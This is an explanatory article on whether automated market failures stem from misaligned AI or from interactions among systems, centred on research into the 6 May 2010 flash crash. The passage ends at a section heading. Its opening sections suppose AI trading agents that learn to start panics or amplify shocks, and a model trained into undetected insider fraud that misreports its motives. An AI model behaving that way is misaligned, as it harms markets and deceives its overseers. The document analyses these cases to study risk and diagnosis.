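# When automated markets and infrastructure fail: was it misaligned AI or the interaction of many systems?

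## What separates a misaligned system from a harmful interaction between systems?

Automated systems are programs that act without a person approving each step. They trade shares, balance electricity grids and keep online services running. Some follow fixed rules, while others are AI agents, which use a trained model to choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal. When a market or service that depends on many such systems breaks down, one of them may have been pursuing the wrong aim, or each may have done what its owner wanted while their reactions to one another caused the damage. These two problems need different fixes but can look the same from outside.

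Suppose that on an ordinary afternoon the shares on a large exchange lose 8% of their value in six minutes while dozens of AI agents are trading, then win back nearly all of it within half an hour. (The flash crash of 6 May 2010, which involved simpler trading programs, is the best-known real event of this kind.) Several explanations would fit:

- One agent had a bug. It misread a decimal point in a price feed and sold everything it held.
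- One agent followed a bad instruction. Its operator told it to sell a large holding before the close at any price, and it did.
- A person set off the fall on purpose, for instance by placing and cancelling fake orders that the agents took for a rush to sell.
- One agent was misaligned. In training it had learned that panics are profitable, and it started one, though the firm running it never wanted that.
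- The cause was structural. Every agent cut its holdings when prices dropped, as its owner intended, and each sale gave the next agent a reason to sell.
- Several of these combined. The fake orders, say, worked only because so many agents reacted to them in the same way.

The cause would matter beyond the day's losses because such a crash might become a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that shows people a larger danger from AI. If a misaligned agent caused the first AI disaster, that would be evidence that developers cannot reliably give their systems the aims they intend, whereas a structural cause would be evidence mainly about how people had connected the market's systems.

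### The two causes defined

Misalignment means that a system pursues an aim that its developer or operator did not intend. Bugs, bad instructions and misuse by a person are different problems, but distinguishing them from misalignment takes a more precise test. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) count behaviour as misaligned when it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle have predicted, so it must lie in the model or its training. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. In the paper's example, an AI system that jokes about death to a user, without knowing that the user is at a funeral, has made a mistake but is not misaligned.

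They also describe a stock-trading case. A model earns reward in training for making money and loses reward when its overseers catch it trading on inside information, so the training rewards undetected fraud. The model may come to "honestly believe" that its trades were legitimate, perhaps by forgetting the fraud. Misalignment in this sense therefore doesn't require plotting or concealment, and a model asked by an investigator about its motives might give a false answer that it believes.

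The test is harder to apply to the imagined crash because it is unclear what the agent could have predicted. An agent that sells into a falling market follows a rule its designers endorse, and the harm depends on what other traders hold, which the agent cannot see. The harm therefore looks extrinsic, but a capable model trained on records of past crashes might be able to predict that its own sales would deepen the fall. The better such models become at forecasting other traders, the less often anyone can attribute the harm to circumstances the system could not have known.

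A structural cause lies in how systems are connected and respond to each other, so harm can result even when none of them is faulty. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) brought this idea into discussions of AI risk. Analysts at the time mostly sorted the dangers into misuse, where someone uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step in a chain of causes. After an avalanche, they suggested, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off. They proposed adding structure as a third category. Preventing misuse means changing a malicious person's motives or access, and preventing accidents means making engineers more careful. The structural view assumes that in many situations, changing any one party would barely affect the risk.

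Their notion of structure is broad and includes careers, market competition and rivalry between states. Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. Feedback between trading programs is a narrower and more mechanical kind of structure.

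Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms from the dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. One could test the crash against this definition by replacing any one of the agents with a well-behaved one, rerunning the afternoon, and checking whether the market still falls.

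Two cases are hard for this procedure. In the first, a misaligned agent dumps shares to start a slide. The price would dip and recover in a market with plenty of patient buyers, but it falls 8% in a market full of agents that must sell once their losses pass a fixed limit. Either removing the misaligned agent or loosening the limits would have prevented the crash that day. Under the definition, the event counts as misalignment because correcting one system would have prevented it. Yet a regulator who corrected only that system would leave the market as vulnerable to a slide as before.

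The other case has twenty agents, all built on one model with the same unintended aim. Correcting one agent leaves nineteen misaligned, and the market still falls. Under a literal reading of the definition, this is a structural harm, even though every agent is misaligned. If "one system" means the shared model rather than a single copy, the harm counts as misalignment instead.

None of this refutes the definitions, because Shah and colleagues drew up their groups to sort risks by remedy and state that the groups are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. Jess Whittlestone and a co-author, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, go further and treat structure as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that view it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how important the structural causes of a given event were.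 That seems the right way to approach a crash. Investigators can ask whether the outcome would have changed without each suspected cause, and the answer may be yes for more than one.

The word "structural" also carries a judgement about blame. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind plan, commented on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, but that "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. A firm whose agent did the heaviest selling would therefore have an obvious reason to call the failure structural. That label shouldn't settle who is to blame, because in the Uber case the pressure was structural and particular people still chose to turn off the brake.

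### How sound parts make a bad whole

A structural failure usually comes from a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes its own later input. For example, selling lowers prices, and lower prices trigger more selling. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, explains that a system tends toward balance when some signals reinforce a movement and others damp it, but becomes unstable when every signal pushes the same way, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The study adds that a system may not behave well even when its components do.

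Emergent and correlated failures are easy to confuse. An emergent failure appears in the whole system but not when any of its parts is tested alone. In a correlated failure, many systems go wrong at the same time because they share a design, data, a supplier or a trigger. Twenty agents with the same defect would fail together even if each traded in a separate market, and a good enough test of one could expose the defect in all. In an emergent failure, there may be no defect to find until the agents interact. A single crash can involve both kinds of failure, since agents that share a design also tend to push prices in the same direction.

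*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the failures of groups of agents by the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to act together. Conflict, which the report defines broadly, covers any outcome among agents with partly different objectives that could have been better for some without being worse for others. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as in a market.

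In a small but clear demonstration of miscoordination, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on American driving rules and another on Indian rules. Cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle under the American rules and to the left under the Indian ones. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each specialised model had learned its rules correctly, so testing either one alone on its own roads would not have shown a problem.

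Hammond and colleagues cite, as an example of conflict, a 2024 benchmark in which groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even with the most advanced models then tested, the resource survived in only 54% of runs. Those models are old now, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as systems become better at communicating. They do not expect conflict and collusion to fade in the same way, because these problems come from incentives and more capable agents may make them worse.

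A market crash could take any of these forms. If one firm's agents got in each other's way while trying to unwind a single position, that would be miscoordination. If sellers rushed to sell when all of them would have done better by waiting, that would be conflict in the broad sense. If two agents had learned to push the price down together, that would be collusion.

The scheme classifies group failures by their form, so a failure's category does not show whether the cause was structural or a member of the group had the wrong aim. Hammond and colleagues argue that alignment is not enough, because even capable agents that faithfully serve their owners and have very similar objectives can produce disastrous results together. But they also describe some colluding agents as "jointly misaligned".

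### Val and Flo

In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), then an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, imagined two trading algorithms that illustrate the distinction. Both are neural networks that choose and execute their own trades. He was describing possible future systems and said he was not seeing these risks in markets at the time.

"Val" estimates an asset's value and trades when the price differs from it. In calm years this makes prices more accurate and earns good returns. Money then moves from human traders to Val and its imitators, and as more of it enters the same strategy, firms have to borrow more to keep up their returns. If the industry also converges on one best way to build such a model, the market comes to depend on many nearly identical models. An event missing from their training data would hit them all at once. Hall compared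 this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders that almost collapsed in 1998 before the Federal Reserve coordinated a rescue. He called the convergence his intuition and acknowledged that a population of Vals might turn out as diverse as the human traders it replaced.

This can happen without any copy of Val having a wrong aim. A single Val could also malfunction. Hall recalled an image classifier that confidently mistook a panda for a gibbon after a change to the picture too slight for people to see. A tiny movement in prices might likewise flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell", and a human supervisor would struggle to know whether the model had erred or had found something real in the data.

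"Flo" ignores fair value and trades on forecasts of what other traders will do. If it forecasts more selling, it sells too, even when the asset is cheap. Over time it might learn that instability brings the largest profits, and so learn to amplify any shock. Its behaviour on a normal day would not reveal this. Hall distinguishes model failure, where a system does not do what its makers asked, from misspecification, where it does what they asked but they asked for the wrong thing. Flo's amplification of shocks would be misspecification, because its makers asked for profit.

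Whether Flo is misaligned depends on whose intentions count. Hall is concerned with incentives that depart from those of regulators and the public good. Hammond and colleagues define alignment by the wishes of the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. If Flo's owners wanted profit within the rules against market abuse, then Flo is misaligned in the sense defined above. If they knew what it had learned and let it run, the fault is theirs, and the case is closer to misuse. Order records alone could not distinguish these cases, because the trades would be identical and the difference would lie in the firm's intentions.

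Flo's effect also depends on who else is trading. Among patient investors, Flo could move prices only a little. If the market instead held hundreds of Vals with similar limits on their losses, a modest push might be enough to cause a crash. That crash would have two causes, Flo's misalignment and the structure of the market, and neither would be sufficient alone.

### Evidence that fits both

Suppose investigators have narrowed the cause of the imagined crash to either a crowd of Vals that all sold at once or a Flo that amplified a small shock. They know that the market fell 8%, that many agents sold within seconds of each other, and that prices recovered. They can weigh this evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. If a crowd of Vals would produce this pattern about as often as a Flo would,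 the ratio is close to one, and the evidence barely changes the odds between the two explanations.

A fall of 20% would be more alarming than one of 8%, but it would favour misalignment only if misaligned agents were more likely than ordinary ones to cause falls of that size. This is easy to forget when the event is dramatic. Someone who already feared misaligned AI and someone who blames market design can both correctly say that a crash fits their view. The crash helps to decide between them only if it fits one explanation better than the other.

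Other facts would be stronger evidence. A Flo that had learned to profit from panics would probably have made money from this one, while a Val that sold near the bottom would have lost money. So large profits for the agent that sold first would raise the odds that it was Flo, but only moderately, because a value trader can also sell early by luck. A likelihood ratio compares only the two explanations it is given. The quick recovery, for example, is good evidence against traders having learned lasting bad news about the companies, but it barely helps distinguish Val from Flo.

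## What caused the flash crash of 6 May 2010?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% in about five minutes and recovered nearly all of the loss in the next 15 minutes. No news explained either move. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost about 1,000 points during the fall, but the episode is not visible in that day's opening and closing prices alone. Investigators broadly agree on what happened and when, but they have never agreed on the cause.

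### The market and its traders

The fall began in Chicago, in the E-mini S&P 500 futures contract. A futures contract commits two parties to trade at a later date at a price they set now. The E-mini follows an index of 500 large US companies, and the parties settle in cash, at $50 per index point, instead of delivering shares. One contract was worth a little over $50,000 in May 2010. An investor with a large share portfolio can sell E-minis as a hedge, because that position gains value if the shares fall. Price changes usually appear in the E-mini first and reach the share exchanges near New York a few milliseconds later.

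Everyone who trades E-minis sends orders to a single electronic order book, which holds the offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks) that nobody has yet accepted. Traders can see how many contracts are waiting at each of the ten nearest prices on either side, but not who placed the orders. A large sale uses up the bids at the highest price, then those at the next highest, and so on. A book with many waiting orders has high liquidity, which means that traders can buy or sell a lot at once without moving the price much.

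Many of the waiting orders come from intermediaries. A market maker buys from people in a hurry to sell and sells to people in a hurry to buy. It earns the small gap between the two prices and tries to end the day holding nothing. High-frequency traders do something similar, but they use fast programs and trade far more often. Neither had any duty to keep trading in the E-mini when conditions turned bad.

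Arbitrageurs link the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York. When the futures become cheaper than the shares behind them, arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell either the shares or SPY, a fund that holds shares in the same 500 companies. This keeps prices in the two markets close together, but it also spreads a fall in one market to the other.

### The afternoon minute by minute

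Two US regulators investigated: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. Their staffs issued preliminary findings on 18 May 2010 and a final report on 30 September, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects both. The main events ran as follows, in Eastern time:

- **Before 2:32 p.m.** Prices had been sliding all day, with unusually large swings and thinning liquidity.
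- **2:32.** The fund company Waddell & Reed started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it held.
- **2:41 to 2:44.** The E-mini fell by 3%, and share prices followed.
- **2:45.** The E-mini lost another 1.7% in fifteen seconds. By 2:45:28 bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.
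- **2:45:28.** An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders.
- **After 2:45:33.** Trading resumed, and the price soon began to climb.
- **3:08.** The E-mini and most shares were back near the prices they had before the plunge.

Some individual shares moved much further than the index. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. The consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50, while one trade in Apple took place at almost $100,000 a share. Many small investors had left standing instructions to sell if a share dropped below a chosen level, and the fall triggered these when hardly any real buyers remained. The remaining orders included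 "stub quotes", which are set at absurd prices that nobody expects to trade on. *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report Regarding the Events* (2010), from the exchange's owner, CME Group, called for an end to stub quotes.

### The large sale

In the preliminary findings, the regulators' staffs pointed to an imbalance between sell and buy orders and a sudden loss of liquidity in the E-mini. These findings describe the crash more than they explain it. The final report named the Waddell & Reed sale as a trigger and emphasized how the program carried it out. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time.

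High-frequency traders, other intermediaries and arbitrageurs bought the first contracts, and the arbitrageurs passed the selling pressure on to the share markets. Intermediaries don't want to hold much for long, so high-frequency traders began selling the same contracts to one another, which the staffs compared to a game of hot potato. This raised the volume of trading without bringing in new buyers. The program's rule treated volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb, so the extra trading raised the number of contracts it tried to sell. This feedback loop did not require any malfunction. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program aimed to sell 4,500 in the next; if the hot-potato trading doubled the volume, it aimed to sell 9,000.

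One objection to blaming the program for the crash is that its sales were small relative to the market. It sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, so more than half of the sale came after the plunge was over. Even all 75,000 contracts were only about 3% of an average day's trading that week. The program was also designed to keep its sales to 9% of trading volume, which left about 91% to other traders.

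However, volume is a poor measure of the program's relative size because a contract that changes hands ten times is counted ten times, which also made volume a poor guide for the program itself. Net selling is a better measure, and it can be calculated from the account-level data behind Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues' *The Flash Crash* (2017). Between 2:32 and the pause, investors who were reducing their holdings sold 33,944 more contracts than investors who were adding to theirs bought. The program's 35,000 contracts were large by this measure, about equal to the entire gap. Without them, selling and buying by longer-term investors would have roughly balanced if everyone else had behaved the same, although their behavior would have changed somewhat.

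A second objection came from Nanex, a company that sells market data. It argued that the seller only posted offers for others to accept and never sent orders that took existing bids, which would make it hard to blame the program for pushing the price down. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen obtained Waddell & Reed's trading records and found that half of the sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately against existing bids, so the seller did not only post offers.

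A stronger objection to the staff report is that a sale can explain the pressure on prices but not why so few buyers were left in the E-mini, one of the most heavily traded contracts in the world. Most of the later research tries to explain this shortage of buyers.

### The fast traders

Many people suspected high-frequency traders of causing the crash. Kirilenko and his co-authors could judge this better than most because the CFTC gave them a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts and identifying those on both sides of each trade. Using data from the three days before the crash, they selected accounts that traded constantly while holding little. They labelled the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the rest, nearly 200 on an average day, as market makers. The high-frequency traders took part in 34% of trading volume on the three days before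 the crash and 29% on 6 May.

High-frequency traders and market makers could not have absorbed the sale. High-frequency traders as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and market makers never held more than 1,500. When the imbalance exceeded 30,000 contracts, most of it had to go to other buyers, chiefly traders who were probably selling shares against the futures they bought.

To see whether high-frequency traders behaved differently in the crash, the researchers related the change in the group's holdings each second to price changes in that second and the previous twenty. They then tested whether this relationship shifted while prices were falling. It did for market makers, but for high-frequency traders only one of the many coefficients changed noticeably, and a joint test found no significant change.

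High-frequency traders' usual pattern of trading was rather aggressive, so even without changing it could do damage when few orders were left in the market, though it was harmless in a deep one. On normal days they tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell. In the days before the crash they accounted for about 34% of the selling that took existing bids, but for 55% of it in the last 100 contracts before a price drop. They were good at taking the final bids at a price just before it fell. Shortly before the pause on 6 May they sold about 2,000 contracts in this way while the price dropped further, whereas the market makers kept what they had bought until after the pause.

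In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded more directly that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling made it worse. The published abstract includes only the finding that their trading pattern did not change. The two statements are compatible, but a reader who saw only the second might form a different view of who was responsible.

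The data cover trades but not unexecuted orders, which is also a serious gap, so a trader who cancelled every bid at 2:44 shows up only as an absence of trades. The paper is not independent support for the official account, because the staffs drew partly on its preliminary analysis for their report.

### The market makers who may have fled

Another explanation concerns market makers, who lose money when they trade with someone who knows something they don't. They can't identify these traders, but they can see when orders become lopsided. In *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (2011), David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara called order flow "toxic" when it is likely to cost market makers money, and argued that such a flow had driven them out of the market on 6 May.

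Easley and his co-authors measure toxicity by dividing the day's trading into batches of equal volume instead of equal time. For each batch, they take the difference between the volumes started by buyers and by sellers, ignoring the sign, and divide it by the total volume. In a batch of 10,000 contracts with 7,000 started by sellers and 3,000 by buyers, the result is 0.4. The level of toxicity is the average over recent batches, and they found it was abnormally high for hours before the crash.

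High toxicity hours before the crash might explain why the market was fragile that afternoon, but it cannot explain why the break came at 2:41 instead of noon. The measure also uses completed trades, so it can show that market makers had reason to leave but not that they left. Kirilenko's account data give some support to the idea that they withdrew. Market makers' share of trading fell from 10.5% to 9%, some of them did not trade that day, and their response to prices changed during the plunge. A fall of 1.5 percentage points is small, but waiting orders matter more for liquidity than trades do, and the account data do not include them.

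### The broken link between markets

Menkveld and Yueshen also used the seller's records, which had helped them settle the dispute with Nanex, to study arbitrage between Chicago and New York. Normally, someone selling E-minis in Chicago also reaches buyers in New York, because arbitrageurs pass the selling along. If arbitrage fails, the seller has only local buyers. In *The Flash Crash* (2019), which they presented as a cautionary tale about fragmented markets, they argued that this happened on 6 May and that the seller paid heavily for it. According to an article about the same research in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, the stocks whose prices first diverged across trading venues were also the first to crash.

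They describe their own evidence as suggestive, which seems right. They estimate that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY broke down at about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause. By then the E-mini had already been falling fast for more than two minutes, so the breakdown could explain the last and steepest part of the fall, but hardly its beginning.

The breakdown in arbitrage between E-minis and SPY may itself have been a result of the fall in prices. Every trading firm has a limit on the size of its positions. An arbitrageur who keeps buying E-minis and selling SPY while prices move in only one direction will reach that limit and have to stop, even if further trades look profitable. The loss of arbitrage would then have deepened the fall.

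Fragmentation played a clearer role in the absurd prices of individual securities. In *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (2012), Ananth Madhavan measured how widely trading in each security was spread across venues and found that this helped to explain the extreme price moves. Trading was especially scattered in the funds that traded at stub-quote prices. This finding helps explain how the crash spread, but not how it started in the E-mini, which trades in only one place.

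### The man in the bedroom

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, the US government named a suspect who had played no part in the staff report's explanation. Navinder Singh Sarao traded E-minis from his bedroom in his parents' house in London, on some days in larger amounts than almost anyone else in the market. The regulator accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel.

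The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) describes Sarao's technique. His program placed four to six very large sell orders at neighbouring prices, starting at least three or four price steps above the best ask. Whenever the market moved, the program moved the orders with it, so they stayed visible but almost nobody could accept them. Many traders and trading programs compare the number of waiting sell orders with the number of bids and expect the price to fall when sell orders dominate. Sarao could then trade on the movement he had caused. According to the regulator, his orders made up 20–29% of the sell side of the order book for part of 6 May and nearly equalled all the bids combined.

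Sarao left little doubt about his intent. In early 2009 he wrote to a programmer that he wanted to "spoof" the market down when he had bet on a fall. He was extradited to the United States in November 2016 and within days pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, out of 22 original charges. He admitted gains of at least $12.8 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. In the civil case, a federal court ordered him to pay a $25.7 million penalty and surrender $12.9 million in profits, and permanently banned him from trading, according to Hedgeweek's *US Federal Court orders Sarao to pay over USD38m for price manipulation*.

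The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that Judge Virginia Kendall sentenced him in January 2020 to a year of home detention, on top of four months he had already spent in a London jail. Prosecutors had asked that he serve no more prison time, citing his help with other cases and his diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome.

None of this is an official finding on what caused the crash. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), Sarao admitted every allegation in the regulator's complaint, including that he had created artificial prices on at least twelve days, among them 6 May. That is a much smaller admission than having caused the crash. The Justice Department's summary of his guilty plea does not mention the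 crash.

The admission is also weak evidence about what caused the crash. The order settled the civil case without a trial, so no court heard experts argue over what had moved the market, and it bars Sarao from publicly denying the allegations. The criminal charges had carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison, so he would probably have signed whether or not his orders had affected the market at 2:45 that afternoon.

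Judging by figures in the same order, his usual effect was small. He switched the layering program on 3,653 times between 2010 and 2015, for about seven minutes at a time. During those periods the E-mini fell by an average of about 0.025%, slightly more than one tick (the smallest possible price step). The fall on 6 May was about 200 times as large. Traders interviewed by reporters in 2015 were sceptical for similar reasons. In elEconomista's *UK speed trader arrested over role in 2010 flash crash*, Dennis Dick of Bright Trading accepted that the fake orders might have contributed by scaring off a few bidders, but found it absurd that every system would stop bidding because of one big seller.

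The spoofing had run thousands of times without a crash, so it was not enough to cause one by itself. But the crash might still not have happened without it, because spoofing that is harmless in normal conditions could set off a crash in a fragile market.

### Every order, by the millisecond

In another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) took up that harder question before Sarao pleaded guilty. They used the exchange's record of the E-mini order book, which showed every change at the ten visible prices on each side, timed to the millisecond. They also used Nasdaq's order data for SPY and the public record of SPY trades on all exchanges.

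They first checked whether the order book looked as the government described it. They measured imbalance as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of contracts offered to contracts bid for, so zero means balance and one means ten times as many offers as bids. In the half hour before the crash, the imbalance was far above its usual level. The excess offers were all at the fifth to tenth price steps, while the first four steps were fairly even. Several other days in late April and early May had a similar excess without a crash. This pattern fits Sarao's method well and so far supports the government's account.

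The next step was to ask whether such a bulge moves prices. They took 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011 and fitted a simple equation:

r(t) = β₀ + β₁ · d(t−1) + ε(t)

Here r(t) is the percentage price change over five seconds, d(t−1) is the number of contracts offered minus the number bid for in the previous five seconds, and ε(t) is the part of the price change that the equation doesn't explain. The coefficient β₁ measures how much the price changes after an increase in the imbalance d(t−1). They scaled it to 2,400 contracts, the size of Sarao's typical set of orders, and estimated it separately for different depths of the order book.

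At the fourth to seventh price steps, where Sarao's orders usually sat, an extra 2,400 contracts on the sell side was associated with a price fall of 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent). Prices fell about 500 basis points in the crash, roughly 37,000 times as much. The effect was statistically significant only if the sample included 6 May itself. A more elaborate model, which let prices, trades and imbalances influence one another for about two minutes, also produced effects of at most a few hundredths of a basis point.

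From this, Aldrich and his co-authors concluded that Sarao was probably not a "but-for" cause, the legal term for something without which an event would not have happened. They added that even if he was, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen the crash. This mattered for sentencing because US guidelines for fraud count only losses that an offender could reasonably have foreseen.

In a calm market, a regression like this should measure the effect of fake orders quite well. But it averages over tens of thousands of mostly ordinary moments, and the market may not have been in an ordinary state on 6 May. If some programs were set to stop trading once the deep part of the order book became lopsided enough, the fake orders might have had no effect on most days and a large one on that day. Aldrich and his co-authors acknowledge that such a mechanism "cannot be disproven ex-post".

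### A crash with no villain

They then built a simulation to see whether the official account could work without Sarao. It has one asset and three traders. The first represents all ordinary participants. At each step it chooses at random whether to buy or sell, and either trades one contract immediately or adds an order for one to the order book. The other two are high-frequency traders. If the price has dropped by two ticks or more over the last two steps, they sell to every bid at the best price, then post new orders one tick lower. They do the reverse when the price rises.

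Each run lasted 100,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of market time, and counted as a crash if the price moved by 5% in either direction within a minute. The researchers varied how often the ordinary trader could act. To approximate the Waddell & Reed program, they also ran a version in which 54% of the ordinary trader's orders were to sell, instead of 50%.

| Steps that went to the ordinary trader | Crashes per 100 runs, balanced orders | Crashes per 100 runs, extra selling |
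|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2 |
| 70% | 11 | 22 |
| 50% | 53 | 68 |
| 30% | 70 | 81 |
| 10% | 80 | 92 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 100 |

Almost every level of extra selling makes a crash more likely, and a level of 70% doubles the risk, but the mix of traders matters far more. Once ordinary participants withdraw, the two fast traders pass the asset back and forth at ever lower (or higher) prices. A crash can then happen without a large seller, a manipulator or a faulty program, so its cause is almost purely structural.

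Aldrich and colleagues do not claim that real high-frequency traders follow this rule, and they say that other models could produce similar crashes. The simulation shows that the official account is possible. It can't rule out that Sarao contributed to the crash, because the simulated fast traders look only at recent prices and would ignore any number of fake orders deep in the order book.

### The slow data feed

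The millisecond data also revealed an unexpected problem with late trade reports. Firms that trade shares away from the exchanges must report those trades to a public feed, and such trades made up about 18% of SPY's volume that day. From 2:42:45, some of the reports arrived late. They weren't labelled as late, so the price on the feed appeared to jump rapidly between the current price and an older, higher one. The delay reached 90 seconds at 2:46:18, when the rules began to require a label, and the late reports carried one from then on.

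On 6 May, SPY's reported high and low differed by more than 50 cents in 878 quarter-second intervals, all of them after the delay began. On the other days in the researchers' sample, there was at most one such interval.

The late reports may have been a symptom of trading so frantic that some firms fell behind with their reporting, or they may have helped cause the crash. It is reasonable for a program to stop trading while it receives two contradictory prices for the same fund, and if many programs did so, liquidity would vanish. The timing slightly favours the first explanation, since the E-mini was already falling steeply when the late reports began, but the second could still explain what happened after 2:42:45.

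The cause of the recovery is similarly unclear. The CME Group credited its five-second pause with giving traders time to supply liquidity, which led to the rally. But the market kept falling for about fifteen seconds after the pause ended, and turned upward just as the late reports stopped for about five seconds. The pause may have worked with a short lag, or it may have helped only by letting the feed catch up. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing which feeds the trading programs were using and what they did when prices disagreed, and that information was never public.

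### Why the dispute lasted

More data has made it hard to maintain that Waddell & Reed's program only waited passively for buyers, or that Sarao's fake orders normally had large effects. But each research team's data was incomplete. Kirilenko's team knew which account made each trade but could not see cancelled orders. Aldrich's team could see changes in the visible order book but not who made them. Menkveld and Yueshen had one seller's records. None of these datasets shows which traders withdrew their bids between 2:41 and 2:45, or why.

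Only the trading programs' specifications could have shown why the programs acted as they did, and analysts did not have them. With the specifications, analysts could at least have checked whether any program reacted to orders deep in the book or to contradictory prices. Without them, analysts had to guess from the results what rules the most important traders' programs followed, and several different rules would have produced the same results.

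The suspected causes also overlapped. A nervous market, a large sale, fake orders and a faltering data feed all coincided within a few minutes, and there was only one such crash to study. Aldrich and his co-authors compared it with 9 August 2011, when the market was under similar stress and exchange traffic reached a record, but trading stayed orderly. This suggests that stress and heavy traffic were not enough to cause the crash, but the comparison does not show which of the other factors made the difference. The clearest test would be to rerun 6 May with one factor removed, which is impossible to do with the original traders.

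The best-supported account is still that a crude rule carried out a large sale in a market where few traders were willing to hold what was being sold. Fast trading probably made the fall steeper. Sarao probably played a small part, and the role of the data feed remains unresolved.

None of this is evidence of misaligned AI. The programs of 2010 mostly followed fixed rules, and where their purposes are known, they did what their owners wanted. Waddell & Reed's program sold at the rate it was given. Sarao's program placed fake orders because he had asked for one that would, which was misuse. The crash does show how hard such events are to diagnose. Investigators knew the sell program's simple rule and could read Sarao's intentions in his emails, but they still could not agree on what had caused the fall. If the programs had been agents that learned their behaviour, investigators would also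 have had to work out what the agents were aiming to do.

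## Can a joint failure be blamed on one system?

Even if investigators of the 2010 crash had known who placed every order and what rules every trading program followed, they could still have disagreed about who caused it. In a feedback loop, one trader's selling changes how much the others sell, so there is no clear way to divide the damage among them.

### A model of the loop

A small model makes the difficulty exact. Bad news lowers a price by 1%. Automated systems sell in response, and each 1% fall leads to selling that lowers the price by a further g%. That second fall leads to more selling, which takes off another g²%, and so on. If g is at least 0 and below 1, the total fall in percent is:

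1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

The price ends up 2% lower if g is 0.5 and 10% lower if g is 0.9. In the second case, one percentage point of the fall comes from the news and nine come from the loop. Small changes in g matter more as it approaches 1, so a rise from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the fall to 20%. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the price keeps falling until something outside the model stops it, such as a trading halt or new buyers. The model ignores compounding and assumes that every system sells in proportion to the fall, which a system with a fixed loss limit would not do.

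Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated a similar quantity for E-mini futures. Their "branching ratio" n is the average number of further price changes that each price change directly triggers. It was about 0.3 in the late 1990s and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. On 6 May 2010 it rose from 0.72 to a peak of 0.95. By the same calculation as in the model, each external price change led to between two and three others when n was 0.72 and to 19 when n was 0.95. On 27 April 2010, prices had fallen by a comparable amount after a downgrade of Greek debt, but n had stayed in its normal range.

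This suggests that feedback played a much larger part on 6 May than on 27 April. But n counts price changes without regard to their size or direction, so it is not the model's g. The long-run trend is also disputed. *Hawkes processes in finance*, a 2015 review of the statistical method behind these estimates, describes a later analysis in which n had not risen over the decade and was always very close to 1. Even an undisputed estimate would not show which traders were responsible for the feedback, because it would describe the market as a whole.

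### A hundred sellers, or ninety-one

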